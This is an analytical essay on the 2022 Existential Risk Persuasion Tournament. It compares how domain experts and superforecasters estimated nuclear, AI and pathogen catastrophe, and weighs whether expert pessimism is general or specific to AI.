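# Do experts rate every catastrophe as likelier than superforecasters do? What nuclear, biological and climate forecasts say about the disagreement over AI

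## The 2022 tournament and its estimates for each risk

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting exercise about threats to humanity as a whole. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions and how to improve them, ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty were experts, most of whom studied one threat, such as nuclear war or artificial intelligence (AI). The other 89 were superforecasters, generalists who had made unusually accurate short-range forecasts in earlier tournaments.

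By the end of the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The median superforecaster gave about 2%. Nuclear experts also thought a nuclear disaster on that scale was more likely than the superforecasters did, and experts on biological risk gave a far higher chance of extinction by disease. The gap over AI may therefore not need an explanation specific to AI or to the kind of person who chooses to study it.

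Ezra Karger, an economist and the institute's research director, says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that he and the psychologist Philip Tetlock applied for funding in the summer of 2021. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published his own probabilities for each risk in *The Precipice*, and the covid pandemic had made such estimates feel less academic. Karger found little else besides a hasty conference survey and some think-tank reports, and the definitions varied so much that he could hardly compare the figures. From the start, the organisers wanted to ask everyone identical questions, partly to learn whether people who study a risk worry about it more than other people do.

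### Who took part

The superforecasters were recruited through Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company. According to Williams, who wrote up the biological results with the institute, each had either earned the label in a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues or finished among the best in the company's later short-run tournaments. They built their records on questions that usually resolved within a year or two, such as who would win a foreign election or what the price of gold would be, so their accuracy on forecasts for 2100, like everyone else's, is still untested.

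There is no comparable test for identifying experts. The institute advertised, wrote to existential-risk organisations, academic departments and research laboratories, and asked its professional contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted them by publications and work history, and a third settled their disagreements. The organisers wanted the number of experts in each field to roughly match the number of questions about it, which is why AI experts are the largest group. Some experts were early in their careers, and eight of the fourteen in biorisk were graduate students. Karger calls the result "a convenience sample", made up of people who were willing to spend four months on the project.

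In a write-up of the AI results with the institute, Hadshar reverses the two headcounts, giving 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. This must be a slip, because her own table has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions.

### Stages and incentives

Ordinary forecasting tournaments work because their questions resolve within months and forecasters find out how they did. Shortly before the XPT, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and good short-run proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The XPT was meant to address these problems, partly by making participants argue with each other and partly by paying them for something other than accuracy about 2100.

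The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. The organisers then put superforecasters in teams with each other and experts in teams that mixed all the fields, and asked everyone to revise their forecasts. In the third stage, they merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for another round of argument and revision. In the fourth, the members of each team saw what other teams had forecast and could update again. Participants made their own forecasts throughout, but each team jointly wrote a case for its median, with the best arguments for going higher or lower. In all, the participants wrote more than five million words.

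The tournament had 59 questions. All participants had to answer the central ones on nuclear and AI risk, and each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost.

For questions that resolve in 2024 or 2030, the organisers set money aside for bonuses and used a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters earn the most, on average, by reporting what they believe. The quadratic penalty is a simple example. If someone believes an event has probability *q* but reports *p*, the expected penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* = *q*.

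Paying for accurate forecasts doesn't work for questions about 2100, because few people will change an answer for a small payment due in eighty years, and nobody would be alive to be paid for correctly forecasting extinction. For the long-run questions the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts in the field would say, and the organisers rewarded those whose predictions came closest. The idea is that people have to think about the question itself to guess the considered view of a careful group. The method depends heavily on which group they are asked to predict. Karger remarks that someone guessing the opinion of a random passer-by in New York might do best to write down 50%.

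There is some evidence that reciprocal scoring works, at least over short periods. Karger describes an experiment in which he and his collaborators divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups of 500. One group was not paid for its forecasts, another earned money for accuracy, and the third earned money for matching what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both beat the unpaid one. But the questions resolved quickly, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method improves forecasts for the end of the century.

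Hadshar counts the incentives among the XPT's advantages over ordinary surveys, and participants did have reasons to think hard. But according to Karger, the long-run estimates that the institute mainly reports are the participants' own beliefs, which it did not reward. It collected them alongside predictions of other people's estimates, which it did reward. Superforecasters outscored experts on those predictions entirely because they were better at guessing what other superforecasters would say, since both groups guessed the experts' estimates about equally well. In each group, people with higher scores gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. Hadshar is rightly cautious about interpreting this, because superforecasters are a fairly small circle who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

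The organisers also paid for persuasion. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash prizes.

### The lack of convergence

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the results, reports that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. The clearest movement was on extinction by AI, where the superforecasters' estimate fell from 0.5% to 0.38% and the AI experts' fell from 6% to 3%. The gap shrank by about half in percentage points, but the ratio fell only from twelve to eight. Karger puts little weight on this shift. It was statistically significant in a test that treats the forecasts as independent, which they were not after months of discussion. The AI news of that summer may also have reassured some of the experts, regardless of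 what their teammates wrote.

Dropout makes changes of mind even harder to measure. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which introduced the results in July 2023, put dropout at 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters. Karger accepts that this is a serious problem for any claim about who persuaded whom. He thinks it matters much less for the final medians, since the people who stayed hardly changed their forecasts.

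The debate was uneven. Karger, who read it as it happened, recalls experts citing Ord's book as the basis of their forecasts and a superforecaster replying that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. In an account quoted on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that the organisers had spread participants' efforts to persuade each other too thinly over 59 questions. Karger and colleagues write that the deadlock would be puzzling if participants were methodically weighing clues, but less so if they looked for confirmation of their views once they faced less risk of embarrassing feedback.

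Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, but when the Forecasting Research Institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, they mostly stood by their answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the superforecasters and the domain experts about equally accurate overall. Accuracy on those questions also did not correlate with beliefs about existential risk, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The 2022 disagreement is therefore unresolved, and the estimates are the main thing to compare.

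### Definitions and medians

The XPT defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of living humans within five years, or about 800 million people at today's population. Astral Codex Ten points out that it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would meet this threshold. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death may each have killed a fifth of humanity, but over several decades. Extinction means that either all humans die or the world population falls below 5,000, so a war or plague that spared a few remote islands might well not qualify.

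Each question also named a cause. The nuclear questions covered the use of nuclear weapons by states or terrorists, but not weapons tests, accidental detonations, dirty bombs or power station accidents.

The institute reports medians, the middle answer when the answers are ranked. This matters because individual forecasts of such probabilities can differ by factors of a hundred or more, and a few very high ones can dominate a mean. If one of thirteen nuclear experts had moved from near zero to 50%, the mean would have risen by almost four percentage points, about as much as the difference between the groups on nuclear catastrophe. The median might have shifted slightly or not at all. However, the median does not show how widely the members of a group disagree.

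The table gives the final medians for 2100, with the number of respondents in brackets. Domain experts are those forecasting the risk in their own field. The nuclear figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's report on nuclear risk, the AI figures from Hadshar and the pathogen figures from Williams. Williams gives the number of superforecasters as 73 in one place and 77 in another.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
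|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% (88) | 8% (13) |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.074% (88) | 0.55% (13) |
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% (88) | 12% (30) |
| AI extinction | 0.38% (88) | 3% (29) |
| Extinction by pathogens | 0.012% (73 or 77) | 1.01% (7) |

The domain experts' medians are higher than the superforecasters' in every row of the table. How unusual AI looks depends on whether the forecast is for extinction or catastrophe, and on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. For extinction, the AI experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters', and the nuclear experts' is about seven times. For catastrophe, the ratios are nearly six for AI and two for nuclear. In percentage points, the AI catastrophe gap is the widest in the table, at almost ten points, compared with four for nuclear catastrophe.

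The superforecasters thought AI was about half as likely as nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe but five times as likely to cause extinction, so they were not simply dismissive of it.

The two groups agreed on the risk of extinction from non-anthropogenic causes, such as asteroid impacts, which both put at about 0.004%. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked separately about the total risk from all causes, and the experts again gave higher estimates. Their medians were 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction, compared with 9% and 1% for the superforecasters. The expert medians cover every field, including general existential-risk experts, who study threats to humanity as a whole.

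The smallest estimates may be unreliable. The institute put the same questions to several hundred members of the public, whose median for extinction by AI was 2%. It then showed them eight or ten known probabilities of rare events and asked again, and the median fell to one in 30 million. Karger found in a follow-up that some of these people may have been picking the lowest number on offer. As of his 2024 interview with Rodriguez and Harris, the institute had not repeated the exercise with experts or superforecasters. Their estimates would probably change less, because most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters regularly work with probabilities. Still, a forecaster who hesitates between 0.01% and 0.1% is uncertain by a factor of ten, which makes the extinction ratios uncertain too but mostly does not affect the catastrophe figures.

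### Pathogens and climate change

The estimates in the last row of the table were collected differently from the others. The institute's funders worried about information hazards, in this case that discussing how a disease might kill billions could give useful ideas to someone who wanted to cause it. So the organisers left pathogen catastrophe and extinction out of the main tournament and asked about them in two surveys, one before the tournament and one after. Participants gave numbers without written reasons or team debate.

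Fourteen biorisk experts completed the first survey and seven completed the second, which produced the published figures. With seven respondents, the median is the fourth-highest answer, so one more expert could have changed it a lot. The figure in the table is the sum of separate estimates for engineered and natural pathogens. For the superforecasters, these are 0.01% and 0.0018%. The experts' total is more than eighty times as high, which is by far the largest ratio of the five and is based on the least evidence.

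The superforecasters' median estimates of catastrophe were 0.8% from engineered pathogens and 1% from natural ones. Williams reports that experts generally saw a greater risk of mass death from pathogens, especially engineered ones. The tournament itself did include milder biological questions, which participants debated as usual. One concerned a natural pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years. Astral Codex Ten reports estimates of 8% for the experts and 4% for the superforecasters, the same ratio as for nuclear catastrophe.

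Researchers already use these forecasts. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy treats the XPT as "the gold standard" for estimating future biological catastrophes, though he acknowledges that its forecasts may be wrong. His results changed a great deal depending on which group's forecasts he used.

Climate change has no row because the XPT had no question on climate catastrophe or extinction. The institute recruited some climate experts and asked about the extent of warming, on which the two groups broadly agreed, but it didn't ask how likely warming is to kill a tenth of humanity. Any evidence of a climate gap like the nuclear or AI one would therefore have to come from outside the tournament.

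### Three explanations

The general-pessimism explanation is that specialists in any field give higher catastrophe estimates than superforecasters, so the AI gap is one example of a common pattern. An AI-specific explanation is that the gap comes from something peculiar to AI, to the experts who study it or to how superforecasters see it. The sample explanation is that the gaps come from whom the organisers happened to recruit as experts and have little to do with specialist knowledge.

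## The view that specialists are more pessimistic about every catastrophe

The main evidence for the general-pessimism explanation is that people who think one catastrophe likely tend to think the others likely too. The Forecasting Research Institute found strong correlations of this kind in the XPT, where participants with higher estimates for AI also gave higher estimates, on average, for biological risks and the use of nuclear weapons. An AI expert's 12% might therefore reflect that person's general level of worry as much as their knowledge of AI.

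The economist Clancy sets out the case step by step. He wanted to know whether faster science does more good than harm if it also helps people build biological weapons, and was not trying to explain the disagreement over AI. His answer depended on whose forecasts he used, so he had to decide which group was more likely to be right and why the other might be wrong.

### Clancy's argument

Clancy's model needs annual risks, whereas XPT participants gave the probability that something would happen by 2030, 2050 or 2100. If *P*₁ is the probability by 2030 and *P*₂ the probability by 2050, the annual risk *r* between those dates follows from

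1 − *P*₂ = (1 − *P*₁)(1 − *r*)²⁰.

Clancy adjusts the forecasts for an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity by excluding futures in which AI or some other cause has already ended or transformed the world. The experts' adjusted figures are 1.26% by 2030 and 9.06% by 2050, or an annual risk of 0.41% between those dates. The superforecasters' adjusted figures are 0.25% and 1.52%, or an annual risk of 0.06%.

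He then estimates the risks in what he calls the time of perils, a future period when many more people can engineer dangerous viruses. The annual risk of death he derives from the experts' forecasts is 18 times the superforecasters', and the annual risk of extinction is 143 times theirs (0.02286% against 0.00016%). His summary rounds these ratios to 20 and 140. The disagreement about deaths hardly affects his conclusion, because even the experts' figure is too low to cancel the benefits of science. His conclusion depends much more on the disagreement about extinction, which is based on the answers of only seven biorisk experts.

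Clancy sides with the superforecasters partly because of what he calls "correlated pessimism". He accepts that a correlation between estimates of AI risk and biological risk proves little, because advances in AI could make viruses easier to engineer, which gives someone who expects rapid progress in AI a good reason to raise both estimates. He therefore looks at a question with no obvious link to AI. It asked for the probability that non-anthropogenic causes, such as an asteroid impact, a solar flare or a supervolcano, would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The third of respondents most worried about AI put this at 0.14%, and the third least worried put it at 0.01%.

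It is hard to see how knowledge of AI could justify rating an asteroid strike fourteen times as likely. Clancy infers that a general tendency affects the answers on both AI and asteroids, so either the experts are too pessimistic about everything or the superforecasters are too optimistic.

Clancy thinks the experts are more likely to be wrong. People who worry too much about catastrophes are more likely than most to become experts on them, but he sees no reason why people who worry too little should enter forecasting tournaments and do well in them. Superforecasters also find out when they have been too optimistic, because their questions resolve and their scores suffer. Someone who studies pandemics or nuclear strategy can spend a whole career without that sort of correction.

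Experts may give higher figures because they know of dangers that a generalist would miss. Clancy answers that the two groups had months to exchange arguments before they made their final forecasts, so the superforecasters had a chance to hear about those dangers. His answer is fair for nuclear weapons and AI but weaker for his own subject, because participants never debated the questions about extinction by pathogens.

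All things considered, Clancy puts the chance that the superforecasters are right, rather than the experts, at about three in four.

### Worried individuals and worried experts

Clancy's comparison divides respondents by how worried they were about AI, which is not the same as dividing them into experts and superforecasters. A simple model helps to show what this leaves open. Suppose that person *i*'s estimate of risk *j*, in log-odds, is

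*x*ᵢⱼ = *m*ⱼ + *a*ᵢ + *s*ᵢⱼ.

Log-odds are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). On this scale, going from 0.01% to 0.1% is about as large a step as going from 0.1% to 1%. Here *m* is how likely participants think the risk is on average, *a* is the person's general level of worry, and *s* is the person's view of that risk in particular. The figures of 0.14% and 0.01% are evidence that *a* varies a good deal from person to person. The general-pessimism explanation also requires *a* to be higher, on average, among experts than among superforecasters. If it is higher by *d*, and nothing else differs between the groups, the experts' odds should be *e*ᵈ times the superforecasters' for every risk.

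Experts and superforecasters in the XPT agreed on the risk of extinction by non-anthropogenic causes. At least this one result does not fit the view, since a group that is generally more alarmed should also be more alarmed about asteroids.

A defender of the explanation could reply that general worry affects forecasts more when evidence is scarce. Geologists can count craters and date eruptions, but there is no comparable record of engineered pandemics or hostile AI systems. This reply seems reasonable, and it is probably the strongest form of the explanation. But a tendency that can be large for one risk and absent for another is much harder to refute, and it no longer predicts how wide the gap over AI should be.

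People may also differ in how they use small numbers. The answers from Clancy's two thirds are only 0.13 percentage points apart. Someone who rarely gives a probability below 0.1% will give high estimates for every rare event without being especially worried about any of them. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suspected that some people all think extinction by AI is possible but extremely unlikely, and express this with wildly different numbers. This is plausible for the smallest probabilities, given how far the public's estimates fell when the institute changed the format of the question. But it can't explain much of the difference between 2% and 12% for AI catastrophe.

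Even a real tendency to rate all risks highly need not be a bias. Some people believe that modern societies are fragile, and that any shock large enough to disrupt food, power and trade would kill a great many people, whatever caused it. This belief would raise their estimates for asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war alike. It may be wrong, but people can give reasons for it. Another reader of the announcement suspected that the cause was personality, and guessed that people high in neuroticism start from a strong assumption that the world is dangerous. He suggested giving all participants personality tests. That would be an easy way to find out how much of *a* is temperament.

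### Why specialists in any field might give high estimates

Clancy's suggestion about careers would apply to any catastrophe. If people study nuclear war because it already frightens them, nuclear experts will be more worried than other people before they learn anything about it. Recruitment through existential-risk networks could strengthen this effect. The effect should be about as visible in new graduate students as in professors. If these experts are fearful in general, they should also give high estimates for pandemics and asteroids.

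Detailed knowledge could have a similar effect. A specialist in nuclear weapons can describe one false alarm after another, and people tend to judge an event more likely when they can easily picture how it would happen. The many days on which nothing went wrong are less memorable. But some of these routes to disaster are real, and an expert who knows about them should give a higher estimate than someone who doesn't. This knowledge misleads specialists only if they are better at imagining how things could fail than what would prevent the failure.

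Experts also have career incentives to exaggerate the value of what their profession knows, as Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) point out in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. If these incentives bias forecasts, specialists in the spread of nuclear weapons should expect too many countries to acquire them, and specialists in separatism should expect too many border conflicts. The incentive has limits, because an expert who keeps raising false alarms eventually loses credibility.

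Vivid knowledge and professional reward would raise a nuclear expert's estimate of nuclear war but not their estimate of a pandemic. These two mechanisms could produce a gap between specialists and generalists in every field, in which case the AI gap would need no separate explanation. But they would not make people who worry more about AI also worry more about asteroids. Clancy's correlation is therefore evidence that worried people become experts, and it provides little evidence for or against the other mechanisms.

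### The possibility that superforecasters are too low

The gap between two groups' forecasts doesn't show which group is closer to the truth. The nuclear experts' median for the chance of nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was 8% and the superforecasters' was 4%, and either could be right. In the model above, raising every expert's *a* by some amount has the same effect on the gaps as lowering every superforecaster's *a* by that amount, so the pattern could come from experts overrating every catastrophe or from superforecasters underrating every catastrophe. Both could be happening, and one commenter on the announcement thought they were.

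Superforecasters may lean towards optimism partly because of the feedback that Clancy credits with correcting them, though he cannot see why they would lean that way. Most tournament questions cover only a year or two, and the world usually changes little in that time, so forecasters rightly learn to discount dramatic predictions. That habit may not work as well for forecasts about the rest of the century.

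Forecasters also learn very little about small probabilities from feedback. Under the quadratic penalty described earlier, someone who reports *p* when the true probability is *q* loses, on average, (*p* − *q*)² more than someone who reports *q*. If the true probability is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%, the expected loss is 0.000081 per question, which is too small to notice. Over a hundred independent questions like this, there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the forecaster who said 0.1% scores better than one who said 1%. Forecasters can learn from a tournament to say 60% rather than 30%, but they would need an enormous number of questions to learn the difference between 1% and 0.1%, the sort of difference that separates the groups on extinction. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic scoring rule for extreme risks, because it heavily penalises anyone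 who puts a tiny probability on something that then occurs.

The long horizon could also lead to low estimates. If the risk of nuclear war is 1% a year and each year is independent, the risk over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%. People might instead add the yearly risks and get 100%, or average them and get 1%. Tetlock and colleagues compared forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years and found that most people who started at 10% or more raised their estimates too little for the longer periods, assuming the risk stays constant. Superforecasters who start from the short periods they know best could make this mistake for every risk. Experts could make it too, though in that study the specialists on nuclear proliferation came closest to the correct arithmetic.

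Some evidence from the XPT supports Clancy's view that feedback keeps people careful. Karger and colleagues report that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones, which might soon be proved wrong. They also overestimated how worried other participants were about AI in the long run. This fits the idea that worry has more influence on forecasts that nobody can check. But it doesn't show that the long-range forecasts are mistaken, since someone can consistently expect little to happen by 2024 and a disaster by 2080. Superforecasters have no feedback on 2080 either, so the shortage of feedback that Karger and colleagues described before the tournament affects both groups.

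Some accurate forecasters give higher probabilities of AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster does. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed to two of the strongest performers in a forecasting contest run by the blogger Scott Alexander: Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters, and Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. The reader admits that this is a tiny sample, that he partly picked it himself, and that the members of such groups influence each other.

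### Accuracy on questions that have resolved

A general tendency that makes one group's estimates wrong might also show in forecasts that can be checked. Clancy, writing in 2024, had little evidence of this kind and relied partly on how well participants predicted each other's answers, for which they could win prizes. The superforecasters in the top fifth for this skill put the risk of extinction from all causes at 0.4%, and those in the bottom fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the corresponding figures were 1.1% and 32%. Clancy suggests that people who can predict what others will say probably understand the arguments best.

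XPT participants who predicted others' answers well may just have known the other participants, which would give little reason to trust their own forecasts. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts about computer systems that could have experiences of their own, gives the same warning about a similar exercise, where skill may have reflected a good guess about who was in the sample. That skill was largely unrelated to what respondents believed about the subject, although it was associated with some expectations of faster growth in the number of digital minds.

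Clancy also cites two track records. In a 2023 survey by Rhys, academics and superforecasters forecast the effects that development programmes would have after two to nine years. Their best guesses were about equally accurate, but the superforecasters were better at giving ranges that contained the answer. For a 2014 report by Gary Ackerman, futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the chance that various groups would carry out a biological attack between 2013 and 2022. Their probabilities add up to 1.23 expected attacks at the low end of their ranges, 2.75 at the midpoints and 5.4 at the high end, while Clancy counts one actual attack.

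A single attack is closest to the low estimates, but this is weak evidence that the experts exaggerated. If attacks occur independently and the correct expected number is 2.75, the chance of seeing one or none is about 24%. If the high figure is correct, the chance is still about 3%. An expert could also be right about how often small groups attempt an attack and badly wrong about the chance that one kills a tenth of humanity, or the other way round.

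The 38 resolved XPT questions are a better test, because both groups answered them under the same rules. Neither experts nor superforecasters were noticeably more accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public who answered the same questions did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

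The table shows some large errors that are not visible in the average. For AI, it gives the probability each group assigned to what happened, and for climate technology, each group's median forecast. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are standard tests of language models' mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Outcome |
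|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | Higher than expected |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | Higher than expected |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | Higher than expected |
| AI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | July 2025 |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50/kg | $3.50/kg | $7.50/kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from air, 2024 | 0.32 Mt | 0.60 Mt | 0.01 Mt |

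Both groups expected too little progress in AI and too much in climate technology. The experts did better on AI, giving the four AI outcomes an average of 24.6% against the superforecasters' 9.7%, but worse on climate technology. In all six rows the experts expected faster technical change than the superforecasters did, including welcome changes such as cheap hydrogen and captured carbon. A tendency to expect rapid change in one's own field would fit this pattern better than pessimism does, and it could raise estimates of disaster as well as of progress. But six questions, chosen because the results were surprising, are not enough to establish such a tendency.

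Accuracy on these questions did not correlate with estimates of long-term risk, which matters more for Clancy's argument. If general pessimism reflected generally poor judgement, the most worried participants should have been less accurate.

This is slight evidence against inferring that the specialists' pessimism is mistaken because it is general. Individual participants in both groups did no better than rules that assumed nothing would change or current trends would continue. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. Results on such questions can identify a forecaster who expects a crisis every year, but they can't show whether 1% or 10% is the better estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by 2100.

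Questions that resolve in 2030 will help a little, including those on the use of nuclear weapons and the number of international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths. Experts and superforecasters both expected about two of these emergencies, so their difference in general worry did not lead to different forecasts for a serious but familiar kind of outbreak.

### Specialists' forecasts over 25 years

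Long before the XPT, Tetlock tested whether specialists forecast well in their own fields. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reported on experts' forecasts of political and economic events one, three or five years ahead, both inside and outside their specialisms. According to Tetlock and colleagues, specialists struggled to forecast better in their own field than experts from other fields. They also had trouble beating simple extrapolation on changes of leader, changes of policy and the state of the economy. Reviewers often concluded that experts do no better than chance, but the book did not find this.

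These results are a reason not to defer to specialists automatically. But specialists can be inaccurate without being alarmist, since their forecasts can be too low as well as too high. The later study by Tetlock and colleagues is more useful here because it measured the direction of the errors and covered periods of up to 25 years.

In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked forecasters how likely various countries were to declare that they had nuclear weapons, and to back the claim with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about secessions and border changes. Participants counted as proliferation experts if they had spent a good part of their careers on nuclear weapons or, in 1997, had written on the subject. Four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 met this standard. All the outcomes were known by 2022.

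Tetlock and colleagues used the answers to test their own hypothesis that experts raise false alarms to make their work look important. On average, forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, but experts did so less than non-experts. When non-experts gave a country a better than even chance of becoming a nuclear power, they were wrong in 37 of 83 cases (45%), compared with 15 of 66 (23%) for experts. The experts' forecasts below 50% were also wrong less often, with the event happening in 2% of cases, compared with 4% for non-experts.

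*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up analysis, found that the specialists' advantage also grew with the length of the forecast. It measured, in effect, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a country that acquires the bomb than to one that does not. For 25-year forecasts, this chance was 0.97 for specialists and 0.89 for generalists.

On border changes, by contrast, specialists in separatism and territorial disputes were no more accurate than non-specialists, with an average quadratic penalty of 0.097 against 0.092. Borders changed in 9 of the 40 cases over 25 years, more than either group had expected on average, so the specialists were not alarmist. A commentary, *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* (2023), suggests that nuclear proliferation is technical enough for even a well-informed outsider to miss important things. If that is right,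 whether a specialist's higher estimate deserves weight depends on the field.

The study also offers evidence on whether people who worry about one danger tend to worry about others. In 1997 Tetlock asked the same 34 people for the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Their answers had almost no correlation with how many new nuclear powers they expected. People who thought deterrence was fragile saw a much greater risk of nuclear war at every horizon, with correlations from 0.55 for the next ten years to 0.77 for the next hundred, but that belief had no correlation with forecasts of proliferation. A sample of 34 could easily miss a moderate correlation, but there is no sign here of the common factor that Clancy saw in the XPT, even though nuclear war and proliferation are far more closely related than AI and asteroids.

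The specialists did not give higher estimates of nuclear war either. The proliferation experts put the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon within ten years at 5%, compared with 13% for the others. Over 25 years the estimates were 11% and 18%. The two groups' estimates were almost identical over 50 years (29% and 30%) and 100 years (40% and 42%).

For the shorter periods, this is the opposite of what the general-pessimism explanation predicts, but the comparison with the XPT is loose. The generalists were not superforecasters, and the use of a single nuclear weapon in battle is a far smaller event than the death of 800 million people. Forecasters also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so they could not express a difference between 0.1% and 1%, and 65% of their answers about proliferation and borders were zero.

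The lower estimates scored better because nobody used a nuclear weapon between 1997 and 2022. That doesn't prove the lower estimates were right, since a forecaster who gave an 18% chance of a war that didn't happen may have judged the risk correctly. Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores as if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007. The experts' average penalty would have been 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the non-experts, and the experts would have looked too complacent.

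## The view that AI still needs an explanation of its own

Even if specialists are more pessimistic than superforecasters about every catastrophe, people could still disagree about AI for reasons specific to AI. Someone who holds this view can accept that the two groups differ on nuclear and biological risks, and even that a general tendency produces those gaps, and still ask what else contributes to the gap over AI.

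### What the AI explanations predict

The disagreement over AI has four main possible explanations. AI experts may know technical facts that superforecasters don't. The experts may also expect AI to become much more powerful this century. Superforecasters may suspect that recent progress in AI is hype. People who worry about AI may have formed their beliefs together, so their estimates are not fully independent.

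Some participants in the tournament suspected hype. The superforecaster McCluskey wrote afterwards that he had mostly forgotten there were smart people who thought the recent advances in AI were mostly hype, and that he was unprepared to argue with them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) quotes him as one of several participants and readers who doubted that the two sides had really engaged with each other.

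Most of these explanations don't predict a gap over nuclear weapons or disease. Knowing how to train a neural network is no reason to raise an estimate of nuclear war, and the nuclear experts who were compared with superforecasters need not have that knowledge. Suspicion of AI hype shouldn't change anyone's view of nuclear war either. If that suspicion extends to other new technologies, as it might, superforecasters would give low estimates for engineered pathogens but not for natural ones. Shared belief among people who worry about AI would raise the nuclear and biological estimates only if those people also shared beliefs about those risks and the organisers had recruited nuclear and biorisk experts from among them.

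Expecting very powerful AI is the exception, because such systems might start wars or design diseases. People who expect them should give somewhat higher estimates for nuclear war and engineered pathogens late in the century, but not for natural pathogens. Their estimates for 2030 should hardly differ from other people's.

A gap over nuclear war therefore mostly neither confirms nor refutes these explanations. Forecasts about AI itself are a better test. If technical knowledge matters, AI experts should forecast AI better, and there is some sign of this in the questions that have resolved. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the experts expected an AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters in 2035. But a five-year difference over a mathematics competition seems a weak basis for an eightfold difference over extinction. Rosenberg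 and colleagues also note that the two groups often agreed about short-term developments in AI while disagreeing about where they would lead.

### Two causes of one gap

If experts rate nuclear, biological and climate catastrophes, as well as AI catastrophe, as likelier than superforecasters do, that would suggest a shared cause. It wouldn't show whether the disagreement over AI also has a cause of its own. Finding out would require measuring how much larger the gap is for AI than for the other risks, or looking directly for a cause specific to AI.

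In the same way, a gap in every field refutes only the claim that AI-specific causes are the whole story. They could still be most of the story for AI. In the model of individual worry described earlier, the gap on risk *j*, measured in log-odds, is

*d* + *t*ⱼ,

where *d* is again the experts' extra general worry and *t*ⱼ is whatever separates the two groups on that risk in particular. If general worry doubled the experts' odds for every risk, and something peculiar to AI doubled them again, their odds for an AI catastrophe would be four times the superforecasters'. The nuclear gap would show the first doubling and give no hint of the second.

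The nuclear gap measures *d* only if nothing specific to nuclear weapons contributes to it, which is doubtful. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, the two groups gave similar median probabilities that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030. The median was 4% for superforecasters and 4.5% for nuclear experts, though only four of these experts answered. The medians for extinction are much further apart. The institute suggests that the groups may have disagreed more about nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from nuclear explosions might cause, than about whether a nuclear war would happen. Some participants thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that even a global war would. Pessimists may be quicker to believe climate models that predict severe cooling, but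 people can also disagree about the effects of soot without differing in temperament.

Each field may have its own unrelated reasons for disagreement. If these were equally likely to push the experts' estimates above or below the superforecasters', the experts would have the higher estimates for all three of nuclear weapons, pathogens and AI one time in eight. This favours a common cause, but not by much.

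If experts' general pessimism predicted a gap with superforecasters as wide as the one over AI, and there were no separate evidence of another cause, an AI-specific explanation would be unnecessary. An AI-specific cause might still exist, because experts' knowledge could raise their estimates while some other peculiarity of AI lowered them by the same amount. But general pessimism would already account for the whole gap.

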